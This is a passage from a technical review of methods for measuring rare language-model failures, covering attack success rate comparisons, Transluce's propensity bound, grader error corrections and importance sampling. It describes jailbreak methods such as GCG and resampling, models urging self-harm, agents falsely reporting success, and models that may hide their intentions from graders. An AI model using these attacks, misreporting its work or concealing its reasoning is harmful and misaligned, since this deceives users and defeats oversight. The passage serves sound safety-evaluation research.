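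The result also depends on how failures are spread over the goals. Suppose Model C always complies with 20 of 100 goals and never with the rest, while Model D complies with each goal 20% of the time. With one attempt per goal, both have a success rate of 20%. With 49 attempts per goal, Model C stays at 20% and Model D reaches almost 100%.

The stopping rule also affects the measured success rate. A tester who keeps going until something works will report a 100% success rate for any model that can fail at all. Stopping at the first success can also distort the rate per attempt. If the tester averages one divided by the number of attempts across goals, an elicitation probability of 5% will appear to be about 16%, because a few early successes dominate the average. Dividing total successes by total attempts avoids most of this error.

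Picking the input that elicited the behavior most often in a search creates a similar bias. If 1,000 candidate prompts each have a true elicitation probability of 5%, and the evaluator samples 20 answers to each, there is a better than 90% chance that at least one prompt will elicit the behavior five or more times. That prompt will appear to have an elicitation probability of at least 25%. The evaluator has to sample fresh answers to the chosen prompt and discard the answers used to select it.

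### Comparisons between attacks

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support conclusions about which model is safer or which attack is stronger. It sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison: the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and they must measure those quantities accurately. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

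Their main example is a study that compared two jailbreaks, which are attacks that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model samples its answers. It had a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, which optimizes extra text attached to the request. But Generation Exploitation generated 392 answers per request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG ran for 500 optimization steps and then generated a single answer. As the table shows, at least one of 392 attempts will nearly always succeed if the chance per attempt is 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the texts from its intermediate steps.

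Another experiment tested whether the sampling settings themselves made Llama 2 more vulnerable. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under most settings. With 49 answers per request, it rose as sampling became more random, because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

One study compared 17 jailbreaks, each given about 50 attempts per goal, with a baseline of sending the plain request once. The baseline succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times with a high randomness setting, the success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, and most were below 60%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the graders were not identical, but anyone who claims that an elaborate attack works should at least show that it beats repeating the plain request.

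That 83% probably includes some proper answers to harmless requests. The 160 supposedly harmful requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political category. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

Grading errors can create differences in measured failure rates where none exist. For example, two models might both fail on half of the attacks, with a grader that is 80% accurate on each. If the grader misses more of the first model's failures and raises more false alarms on the second, the measured rates could be 46% and 60%. Grading errors can also vary between attacks. Attacks that append nonsense text may produce confused answers that graders mistake for harmful ones.

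Repeated attempts produce more false alarms as well as more real successes. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a model that never fails will appear to fail on 98% of goals after 392 attempts at each. Real grading errors probably cluster on certain goals, which would reduce the inflation. Definitions of success also vary. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes when it compares graders, so a developer who counts only complete ones would get a lower rate from the same answers.

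### Transluce's propensity bound

An investigator model that learns from its successes in causing failures has trouble when those failures are rare. If one prompt leads to a failure once in a million answers and another once in ten million, a thousand answers to each will very likely contain no failures. Both prompts then get the same reward, and the investigator can't learn that the first causes failures more often.

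The nonprofit research lab Transluce addressed this in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, published in June 2025. Its solution takes answers from a second model (the proposal), which shows the target behavior much more readily than the target model does. The evaluator then calculates how likely the target model would have been to write the same answers. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which builds on the method, describes the reward for a prompt x and an answer y from the proposal as a grader's score plus a correction:

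reward = S(x, y) + ln [p(y | x) / q(y | x)]

Here S is the score, p is the probability of the answer under the target model, and q is its probability under the proposal. A prompt scores higher if it makes the proposal's bad answers more likely under the target model, even before the target model has produced one.

The average of this reward is the propensity bound, or PRBO. To see why it is a bound, start with the target model's own answers and rewrite the average as one over the proposal's answers:

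ln E_p[e^S] = ln E_q[e^S × p/q] ≥ E_q[S + ln(p/q)]

The last step uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. If S is 0 for a clear failure and extremely negative otherwise, e^S is 1 for a clear failure and practically 0 otherwise, so the left side is the logarithm of the elicitation probability. With a graded score, the left side reflects both how often and how strongly the model shows the behavior. If the proposal can't produce some of the target model's answers, the first equals sign becomes ≥, and the bound still holds.

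Suppose every answer from the proposal is a clear failure and the average of ln(p/q) is −13.8. The target model's elicitation probability is then at least e^(−13.8), or about one in a million. If a new prompt raises the average to −11.5, the bound rises to about one in 100,000. The investigator gets a higher reward for the new prompt, even though neither prompt would produce a visible failure in an ordinary test.

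The bound is close to the true value only if the proposal's failures use the same wording as the target model's. If an answer is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and each token is on average half as likely under the target model as under the proposal, the bound is a useless 2⁻¹⁰⁰, even if the target model often fails with different wording. So a high bound shows that a prompt is dangerous, but a low one doesn't show that it is safe. Calculating the bound also requires the target model's probabilities for a given answer, which many commercial services don't provide.

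Transluce used its grader to keep the prompts natural. According to *Oversight Assistants*, an essay by one of the lab's founders, the grader judged whether the harmful advice was realistic, authentic and unexpected, which presumably rules out prompts that simply ask for it. The lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce* page lists Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 as the models tested, and reports that some encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In one case, a simulated user who seemed anxious and depressed asked Qwen for advice, and Qwen recommended self-injury as a reminder of being alive. *Oversight Assistants* says that in this and earlier work, the lab searched more than 40 million tokens of input and also found hallucinations, anger at the user and support for delusions.

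These results show that the failures don't require bizarre inputs. But the bound applies only to the answer once someone has sent the prompt. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann says that the lab's search methods don't establish how likely the situations they find are to occur in the real world. She suggests measuring behavior on real user data where it is available, or building realistic simulated users.

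*BLOOM-WILT* ties its search to likelihood in another way. It skews the target model's choice of words but excludes any token to which the unmodified model assigns too low a probability. The resulting answers were, token by token, at least as likely as those from ordinary sampling. Such an answer can still be rare. If it contains three unusual word choices, each with a 1% chance, it will read naturally but occur only about once in a million samples.

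### From found failures to measured rates

Search results can still help estimate a rate if the evaluator treats them as descriptions of inputs to look for. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) took the first steps toward this in *WeirdChat*. Their automated searches of six open-weight models found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior, such as making up the user's name or switching to Russian. The researchers grouped similar prompts into patterns, then sampled many new answers to estimate how often each behavior occurs. The rates ranged from 1% of answers to nearly all of them. Rarer failures are probably missing because a search can only record failures that occur while it runs.

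The searches also exploited gaps in the grading rules. An early grader for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the search collected such cases. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review what each search found and revised the rules until the grader consistently agreed with the reviewers. An optimizer will tend to find whatever the grader gets wrong, so evaluators need to check the grader on the search's results, even if it is accurate on ordinary answers.

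Each pattern can then become a stratum, one of the non-overlapping groups into which the evaluator divides inputs before sampling. Suppose a search finds that a model gives dangerous advice when people describe themselves as a financial burden on their families. The evaluator defines that group by what users write and uses a filter to find 20 examples in ten million real conversations, so the group makes up at least two conversations per million. The evaluator should then estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many answers to each of those 20 real inputs, because the search's own prompts were selected for being unusually effective. If the model fails on 1% of the answers, the group contributes about two failures per 100 million conversations. As with filtering, the evaluator still needs to sample the rest of the traffic at random.

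Methods that explore nearby inputs can also start from failures already found. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that red teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely it is to fail. Their method uses the most severe cases at one stage as seeds for the next. They can calculate a probability because the seeds come from a prompt distribution fixed in advance. A prompt found by unrestricted search has no such link to a distribution, and exploring its neighbors doesn't create one. But such a prompt can show where a proposal distribution for importance sampling should put more weight, as long as the proposal also covers failures the search missed.

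### When the worst case is what counts

*BLOOM-WILT* argues that an example of a failure is more useful than an estimate of its probability. Developers can study a transcript to find out what went wrong, train the behavior out of the model, or use the transcript to improve a monitor. This argument is convincing for a single serious failure, but a developer with 1,300 patterns to fix still needs some idea of which ones users will encounter.

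The bias of adversarial search is partly useful when testing for misuse, because determined attackers also optimize their inputs. The average over traffic is the right measure for a user who gradually slips into a delusion, since that user sends whatever comes to mind. But someone who wants help with a weapon chooses the input, tries again after a refusal and can copy what has worked for others. The natural rate of a successful attack may be zero until someone posts it online. Forecasts of the worst input among many, such as those by Jones and colleagues, assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and an attacker who adapts to the model's answers violates that assumption.

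The relevant quantity is then the chance that an attacker with certain goals and resources succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend writing a probabilistic threat model that specifies what counts as success, which goals attackers have, and what constraints they face. The constraints can change this chance considerably. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the service closes an account after five attempts, an attacker with one account succeeds 23% of the time, compared with 99.4% for an attacker who gets 100 attempts. An attacker with ten accounts succeeds 92% of the time, so a developer who relies on closing accounts also has to estimate how many a determined attacker can open.

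## Grading responses when true cases are rare

Sampling, filtering, synthetic generation and adversarial search all end with a grader, usually a language model because few developers can pay people to read a million answers. A grader can miss true cases, which lowers its recall, or flag harmless answers, which lowers its specificity. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that the grader leaves unflagged, and the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.

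Suppose a grader has 90% recall and 99.9% specificity. On a balanced test with 1,000 bad answers and 1,000 harmless ones, it flags 900 of the bad answers and one of the harmless ones. Almost every flag is correct, and most developers would happily use it.

Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It grades a million answers from real traffic, where the true rate is 10 bad answers per 100,000. It flags 90 of the 100 bad answers and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The apparent rate is 109 per 100,000, almost 11 times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged answers are bad.

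In general, if θ is the true rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

real flags / false flags = [θ / (1 − θ)] × (r / f)

A balanced test sets the first factor to 1, so its results are a poor guide to precision in real traffic. This problem affects even behaviors that are only moderately rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates tools for detecting fabricated citations, calculates that if 2% of citations were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 citations GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine. The formula above implies that GPT-5.1 flagged fabricated citations at only about twice the rate it flagged genuine ones.

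### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate. The apparent rate p is made up of true cases caught and harmless answers wrongly flagged:

p = rθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (r − f)θ

Solving for θ gives

**θ = (p − f) / (r − f)**

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It requires a grader that is better than guessing, so that r is larger than f. In the example,

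θ = (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001

which is the true rate of 10 per 100,000.

But if the evaluator believes the specificity is 99.89% when it is really 99.90%, then f is 0.0011 and the corrected rate is −1.1 per 100,000, which makes the behavior appear to be absent. If the evaluator instead believes the specificity is 99.91%, the corrected rate is 21 per 100,000, about twice the true rate.

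Mistakes about recall matter much less. If the evaluator believes that recall is 80% when it is 90%, the corrected rate is 11.3 per 100,000. The variance of the estimate, which Dobi and colleagues give in their account of measurement at Pinterest, has the same asymmetry:

Var(θ) ≈ [Var(p) + θ² Var(r) + (1 − θ)² Var(f)] / (r − f)²

When θ is tiny, uncertainty about recall contributes almost nothing because it is multiplied by θ², while uncertainty about false positives counts in full. Pinterest therefore tunes its labeling prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

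### Regrading every flagged answer by hand

The simplest remedy is to have people check every flag. If they confirm K cases among N graded answers, the estimated rate is

θ = K / (N × r)

In the example, they would read the 1,090 flagged answers out of a million and confirm 90 of them. This gives a rate of 9 per 100,000, or 10 per 100,000 after dividing by the recall, with a relative standard error of about 11%. Reading all million answers would reduce the error only to 10%. If the recall is unknown, 9 per 100,000 is still a useful lower estimate.

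This method requires more grading and review as the behavior gets rarer. At a true rate of one in a million, confirming 90 cases means grading 100 million answers and reviewing about 100,000 flags. Reviewers' mistakes also matter more. If they wrongly confirm one in 1,000 false flags, they add about one false case to the 90 real ones in the first example. At one in a million, they add about 100, so more than half of the confirmed cases are false.

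The flagged answers are also likely to be hard to judge. Dobi and colleagues report that the language model's false positives at Pinterest are rarely harmless and usually fall close to the policy's line. A majority vote of three human reviewers had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) about three points higher than a single reviewer's. Voting corrects careless mistakes but can't settle what an ambiguous definition means, and for some answers more than one label may be defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that common ways of collecting and combining human ratings can lead to misleading evaluations in such cases.

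### A stricter second grader

A second language model can check the first one's flags at much lower cost. The pair's false-positive rate is the first grader's rate multiplied by the share of its false flags that the second accepts. The pair's recall is the first grader's recall multiplied by the share of its correct flags that the second accepts. Suppose the first grader produces 1,000 false flags and 90 correct ones per million answers. If the second rejects 95% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the correct ones, 50 false and 81 correct flags remain, so 62% of the remaining flags are correct.

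If the two graders' mistakes were independent, a second grader with 99.9% specificity would leave only one false flag. But an answer that misleads one model is likely to mislead another, so the evaluator has to measure the second grader on the first one's mistakes.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes grading at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Over six months, its graders flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. The company then ran most of its graders several times and counted a failure only if every run agreed, chose the grading model separately for each type of failure, and rewrote many of the instructions to cover only clear and serious failures.

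With the new, stricter graders, the number of flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were real failures rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The number of real failures found also rose, from 24 to 43, so precision improved without a loss of recall. But running a grader repeatedly did not remove mistakes that every run made. One grader, which checks whether an answer addresses every request, flagged 20 cases after five runs of GPT-5.4 agreed on each, and all 20 flags were false.

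The changes gave MagicSchool's analysts a short list worth reading, as intended. They are less suitable for tracking a rate over time, because narrower instructions also change what counts as a failure. At very low rates, most flags are still false even after a good second grader has checked them. With a true rate of one in a million, the two graders in the example above would flag more than 60 harmless answers for every bad one.

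### Measuring specificity on natural negatives

An evaluator can instead leave the flags unchecked and measure the false-positive rate precisely enough to subtract the expected false positives. This means grading a large random sample of real answers, having people label them, and counting how many harmless ones the grader flags. The answers have to come from the same traffic as the main sample. Hand-picked harmless answers may be easier or harder to grade than ordinary ones, and in the example, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate is enough to make the estimate useless.

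A small validation set may be adequate for common outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its estimated false-positive rate was therefore 3.2%, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 9%. That interval would be too wide for the correction to be meaningful for a behavior that occurs in 0.01% of answers.

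To bring the standard error in the example down to 1 per 100,000, the evaluator would need about 12 million natural negatives. People would have to check just the flagged answers, since no others can be false positives, but there would be about 13,500 of them, including some 1,100 real failures. Counting those failures would give the rate to within about 3%, so the correction would be pointless. Measuring specificity separately makes sense mainly if the evaluator wants to reuse the result for later samples, which requires that the grader and the traffic stay the same. Rohlfs and colleagues report that a vendor's upgrade to one grading model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day.

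Pinterest checks random samples regularly but normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the measured bias gets close to the smallest change it wants to detect. In the example, the false-positive rate is 92% of the measured rate.

The measured rate also limits the false-positive rate, because a grader can't wrongly flag more answers than it flags in total. The extremism grader that Williams and colleagues used flagged 4.6 of every 100,000 real GPT-5.4 answers, so apart from sampling error, its specificity must be at least 99.995%. That is far better than in the example, but we still can't tell from it whether most of the flagged answers were real cases or hardly any were.

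### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of machine labels with a few human ones, without estimating recall and specificity separately. The evaluator takes the apparent rate in the large sample and subtracts the grader's average error in a small sample that people have also labeled:

θ = p − (1/m) Σ (machine label − human label)

where m is the number of human-labeled answers, and a label is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a harmless one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the estimate is unbiased if the human-labeled answers are a random part of the whole sample. With unlimited machine labels and a rare behavior, its variance is approximately

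[f + θ(1 − r)] / m

The variance from human labels alone is about θ/m. In the example, f is ten times θ, so adding the machine labels makes the variance ten times larger, because the small human-labeled sample must then be used to estimate the rate of false positives, which are far more common than the failures.

A tuned version called PPI++ avoids this by multiplying the machine labels' contribution by a factor λ, chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. When the grader is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. For rare behaviors, the largest possible reduction in variance is roughly precision × recall. With the example's precision of 0.08 and recall of 0.9, that is about 7%, so PPI++ is only slightly better than using the human labels alone.

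| Use of 10,000 human labels | Standard error per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Label random answers and ignore the grader | 10 |
| Label random answers to measure specificity, then correct | 35 |
| Prediction-powered inference on random answers | 32 |
| PPI++ on random answers | 9.6 |
| Regrade 10,000 flagged answers | 0.35 |

*Precision of each method for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 and the grader in the example. The machine labels are assumed to be free, and the recall is assumed to be known in the second and last rows.*

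Regrading does much better because it uses human labels only on answers the grader has flagged. But it needs about nine million machine-graded answers to produce the 10,000 flags, and its advantage depends on knowing the grader's recall. Prediction-powered inference can also give flagged answers a higher chance of human review and weight them accordingly, much like the weighted sampling used with filters.

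Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that prediction-powered inference is biased unless the human-labeled sample has the same share of true cases as the traffic. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid with a different share if the grader's error rates stay the same. In a sample where half the answers are true cases, the grader in the example misses true cases in 5% of all answers and wrongly flags 0.05%. Plain prediction-powered inference would add the difference to the apparent rate and report about 5,060 cases per 100,000 instead of 10. Evaluators should also avoid reusing the labels from tuning the grader, because this makes the grader's errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026).

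### Experiments on correcting language-model graders

Recent experiments show that correction works for common outcomes. Lee and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, and had GPT-4.1-mini predict the human choices. The uncorrected win rates from its predictions were biased for all six models tested. After a Rogan–Gladen correction based on human labels for 10% of the data, the bias was close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time.

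However, the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Lee and colleagues also derived the condition under which a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than using the same human labels on the answers directly. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met it. At a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a grader with 90% recall would need a specificity of about 99.993% to meet the condition.

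Chen and colleagues compared PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. With human labels for 10% of the votes, the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ also did better in their simulations. However, neither the votes nor the simulations covered rare failures, and the lowest true rate they simulated was 10%, 1,000 times the rate in the example.

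### Why grader errors don't cancel in comparisons

Developers often hope that a grader's mistakes will cancel when they compare two models. Subtracting one apparent rate from the other gives, for rare behaviors,

p_A − p_B ≈ r(θ_A − θ_B) + (f_A − f_B)

if the recall is the same for both. When the false-positive rates are also equal, the last term disappears, but the relative change is still wrong. If a new model halves the true rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000, the apparent rate falls only from 109 to 104.5, or 4%. And if the new model's style raises the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, the apparent rate rises to 114.5. The developer would see a 5% increase in a behavior that had become half as common.

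The same applies to two sets of prompts given to one model. Difficult prompts probably produce more borderline answers, so a grader may have a higher false-positive rate on them than on ordinary traffic.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with real data in which Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. With Mistral Large as the grader, Gemma appeared 12.7 points behind, because the raw scores were too low for Gemma and too high for Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimated error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to each model separately gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

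Fiedler recommends reporting recall + specificity − 1 for each model, and the difference between the models. This number is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a small value magnifies every other error. The values of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen were a clear warning. But a reassuring result is not enough, because in mathematics the difference between the models was not significant, yet the shared correction produced a 9-point gap between models that were practically tied.

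Replacing the grader is a useful but limited check for grader bias. Sheahan and Carroll worried that an OpenAI grader might have favored OpenAI models in their WildChat ranking, so they repeated the ranking with o3 as the grader. Only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. Since o3 is also an OpenAI model, this doesn't rule out a preference that both graders share.

### Why recall is harder to measure

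The cases a grader misses, like those a filter misses, are among answers that nobody has checked. To measure recall on natural data, people have to find true cases without the grader's help. In the example, finding 100 true cases would take about a million human labels, and a recall estimate of 90% would still have a standard error of three percentage points.

When true cases are rare, evaluators often measure recall on invented ones. MagicSchool's new graders caught all 570 failures in a synthetic set, but its staff had designed the failures to be unmistakable and had removed borderline ones. Some graders were tested on only 12 cases, so their true recall even on such obvious failures could be as low as 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues therefore don't present the result as an estimate of recall in real use.

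Recall can be very low on less obvious failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success on tasks they have failed. When each detector could flag 10% of the runs, the best language-model grader caught 13% of these false successes, compared with 10% for flagging runs at random. A small conventional classifier caught 72%, so most of the failures were detectable.

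Sometimes the grader detects a problem but the evaluation doesn't report it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects while the automatic check reported no failures. Across 220 conversations, the grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. The scoring form had no category for such faults, so the grader filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The final check did not use the scores and failed a conversation only for technical errors such as a missing response.

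No formula can correct the rate from a check that never flags anything, because p, r and f are all zero and the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes 0/0. Zhang and colleagues' case also shows that evaluators need to measure the recall of the whole procedure, from the grader's instructions to the reported number, not just the model's ability to spot a fault.

### Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader

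Some kinds of misbehavior depend on what the model concluded before it answered. Williams and colleagues define fabricated facts as information that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. A grader that sees only the answer can't easily distinguish a fabricated fact from an honest mistake. It may miss deception, which lowers recall, or treat honest mistakes as deception, which lowers specificity.

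To measure how much this matters to outside evaluators, Williams and colleagues graded new answers to WildChat conversations with and without the reasoning. For the misaligned behaviors, the estimated rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it. A test on the negative log-likelihood, not on these factors, found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.115). With at most nine categories and three models, the test could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

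Two graders with similar average errors can also flag different answers. A grader without the reasoning could miss 20 deceptive answers, wrongly flag 20 honest ones and still report exactly the right rate. A developer could check for this by comparing the graders' labels answer by answer. The effect also varies by category, as Sheahan and Carroll's result for concealed uncertainty showed.

Reading a model's reasoning helps the grader only while that reasoning is informative. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. The grader's recall would then fall, lowering the measured rate of deception even if the models deceived users just as often.

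## Importance sampling

Even with a perfect grader, plain sampling needs a very large number of answers when failures are rare. Importance sampling reduces that number by drawing from a different distribution, in which bad answers are common, and then weighting the results to correct for the difference. Filtering with weights is similar, but it selects items from a stored collection. Importance sampling generates new inputs or answers, so it can produce cases that no collection contains.

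Let p(y) be the probability that the target model gives the answer y to a fixed input, and let h(y) be 1 if y is a bad answer and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is then

θ = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

where q is the proposal distribution, from which the evaluator draws. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing, as long as q gives some probability to every bad answer that the target model can give. The ratio w(y) = p(y)/q(y) is the importance weight. The sum on the right is an average over answers drawn from q, so the evaluator draws n of them and calculates

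**estimated θ = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ)**

If the proposal gives a certain bad answer 1,000 times as often as the target model does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a case. The same formula works for rare inputs, with p as the reference distribution. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for every such proposal, but its variance can be lower or higher than that of plain sampling.

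### The ideal proposal

The variance is zero if every draw is a bad answer and every weight is the same. The proposal that achieves this is

q*(y) = p(y) h(y) / θ

which is the target model's own distribution restricted to bad answers. Every weight then equals θ, so a single draw gives the exact rate. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown θ. It does show what to aim for: a good proposal makes every bad answer more likely by about the same factor.

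Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that correspond to the two ways of falling short of this ideal:

(relative standard error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the proposal's chance of producing a bad answer, and D is the chi-squared divergence between the target model's distribution of bad answers and the proposal's, which measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different bad answers. The first term is large if bad answers are still rare under the proposal, and the second is large if their weights vary a lot.

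Suppose θ is 10⁻⁵ and the proposal produces a bad answer 10% of the time, with equal weights. D is then zero, and 1,000 draws give a relative standard error of

√(0.9 / 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 9.5%

Plain sampling needs about 11 million answers to match the precision of importance sampling. Both methods yield about 100 bad answers, but bad answers are 10,000 times as common in samples from the proposal distribution.

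With unequal weights, 100 bad answers provide less information than their number suggests. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where the sums run over the bad answers in the sample. If all 100 weights are equal, the ESS is 100. If 99 of the weights are 1 and the last is 99, the ESS is only about 4, because one answer supplies half of the estimate. A low ESS is a clear warning that the estimate is unreliable. Unfortunately, a high ESS can't show that the estimate is accurate.

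### When the proposal misses half of the failures

Suppose the model's bad answers come in two kinds, A and B, each with a probability of 5 in a million. A might be an openly dangerous reply, and B a helpful-looking one with a dangerous step in the middle. The proposal produces A 10% of the time but B only once in a million draws.

A sample of 1,000 draws will then contain about 100 cases of A and, with 99.9% probability, none of B. Every case of A has the same weight, so the ESS equals the number of bad answers, which is its maximum. The estimate will be about 5 in a million, with a 95% interval from roughly 4.1 to 5.9. The true rate is 10 in a million, which is twice the estimate and well outside the interval.

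The estimator is still unbiased, but as in the filtering example, this is only because rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates. About once in 1,000 repetitions of the study, a case of B turns up with a weight of 5, and the estimate jumps to 0.5%, 500 times the true rate.

| Distribution drawn from | Chance of A per draw | Chance of B per draw | Chance that 1,000 draws miss B | True relative standard error |
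|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model (plain sampling) | 0.0005% | 0.0005% | 99.5% | 1,000% |
| Even proposal | 5% | 5% | about 0% | 9.5% |
| Uneven proposal | 9.9% | 0.1% | 37% | 50% |
| Proposal that almost never produces B | 10% | 0.0001% | 99.9% | about 1,600% |

*Effect of uneven coverage on an estimate from 1,000 draws, for a true rate of 10 in a million.*

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage and point out that failures missing from the sample can make D arbitrarily large while the observed ESS stays high. In the last row, under-coverage makes the true standard error larger than that of plain sampling, but the standard error calculated from the sample would nearly always be about 9.5%.

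One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the answers from the target model, as YouTube did with ordinary traffic. If the share is a tenth, the variance is no higher than that of plain sampling with a tenth as many draws. This limits the variance but doesn't help find B, since 100 ordinary answers are very unlikely to contain a case of it.

A more informative check uses bad answers from other sources, such as adversarial search or user reports. The evaluator can calculate the weight each would have had under the proposal. In the example, a single known case of B would have 100,000 times the weight of a case of A, which would reveal the problem. But the check can reveal only kinds of failure that somebody has already found.

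### Estimating the probability of rare inputs

Importance sampling for rare inputs to language models dates from 2024, when Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center published *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate how often a random input makes a model produce one particular token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The models had only one, two or four layers and always output the token to which they assigned the highest probability, so only the input was random.

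Wu and Hilton created eight input distributions in which each token was independent of the others, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of unrelated English words. For each distribution and model, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities and picked 256 target tokens in the required range. Each estimation method could use the equivalent of about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once.

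Two of their four methods used importance sampling. Both needed gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the model's score for the target token:

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** gives higher probability, at each position, to tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The best adjustments depend on which inputs the method is drawing, so it samples a batch, updates the adjustments and repeats. It still chooses each position independently.
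- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs with a high target score. It can therefore find combinations, such as an input that works only if its last two tokens are the same. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from the GCG jailbreak.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target token. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activations on n random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part gives n² artificial activations, or about four billion from 65,000 runs. QLD then counts how many of these would produce the target token. The count is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition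 than being uncorrelated. The simpler method fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and it did barely better than guessing the same number every time.

Both importance samplers beat QLD. ITGIS did better on the smallest models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. ARC was nonetheless more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output. ARC's summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, illustrates the problem with a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible, so a sampler that has to find one will estimate the probability as zero, even though it is easy to work out by treating the output as random.

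Later work was less favorable to the samplers. Many of the raw estimates in the 2024 study were zero, which its scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's estimates using the true probabilities, but an evaluator who knew those probabilities would not need the method. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. For the rarest tokens, both importance samplers frequently found no input that produced the token and reported zero. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, with the largest error for the rarest tokens.

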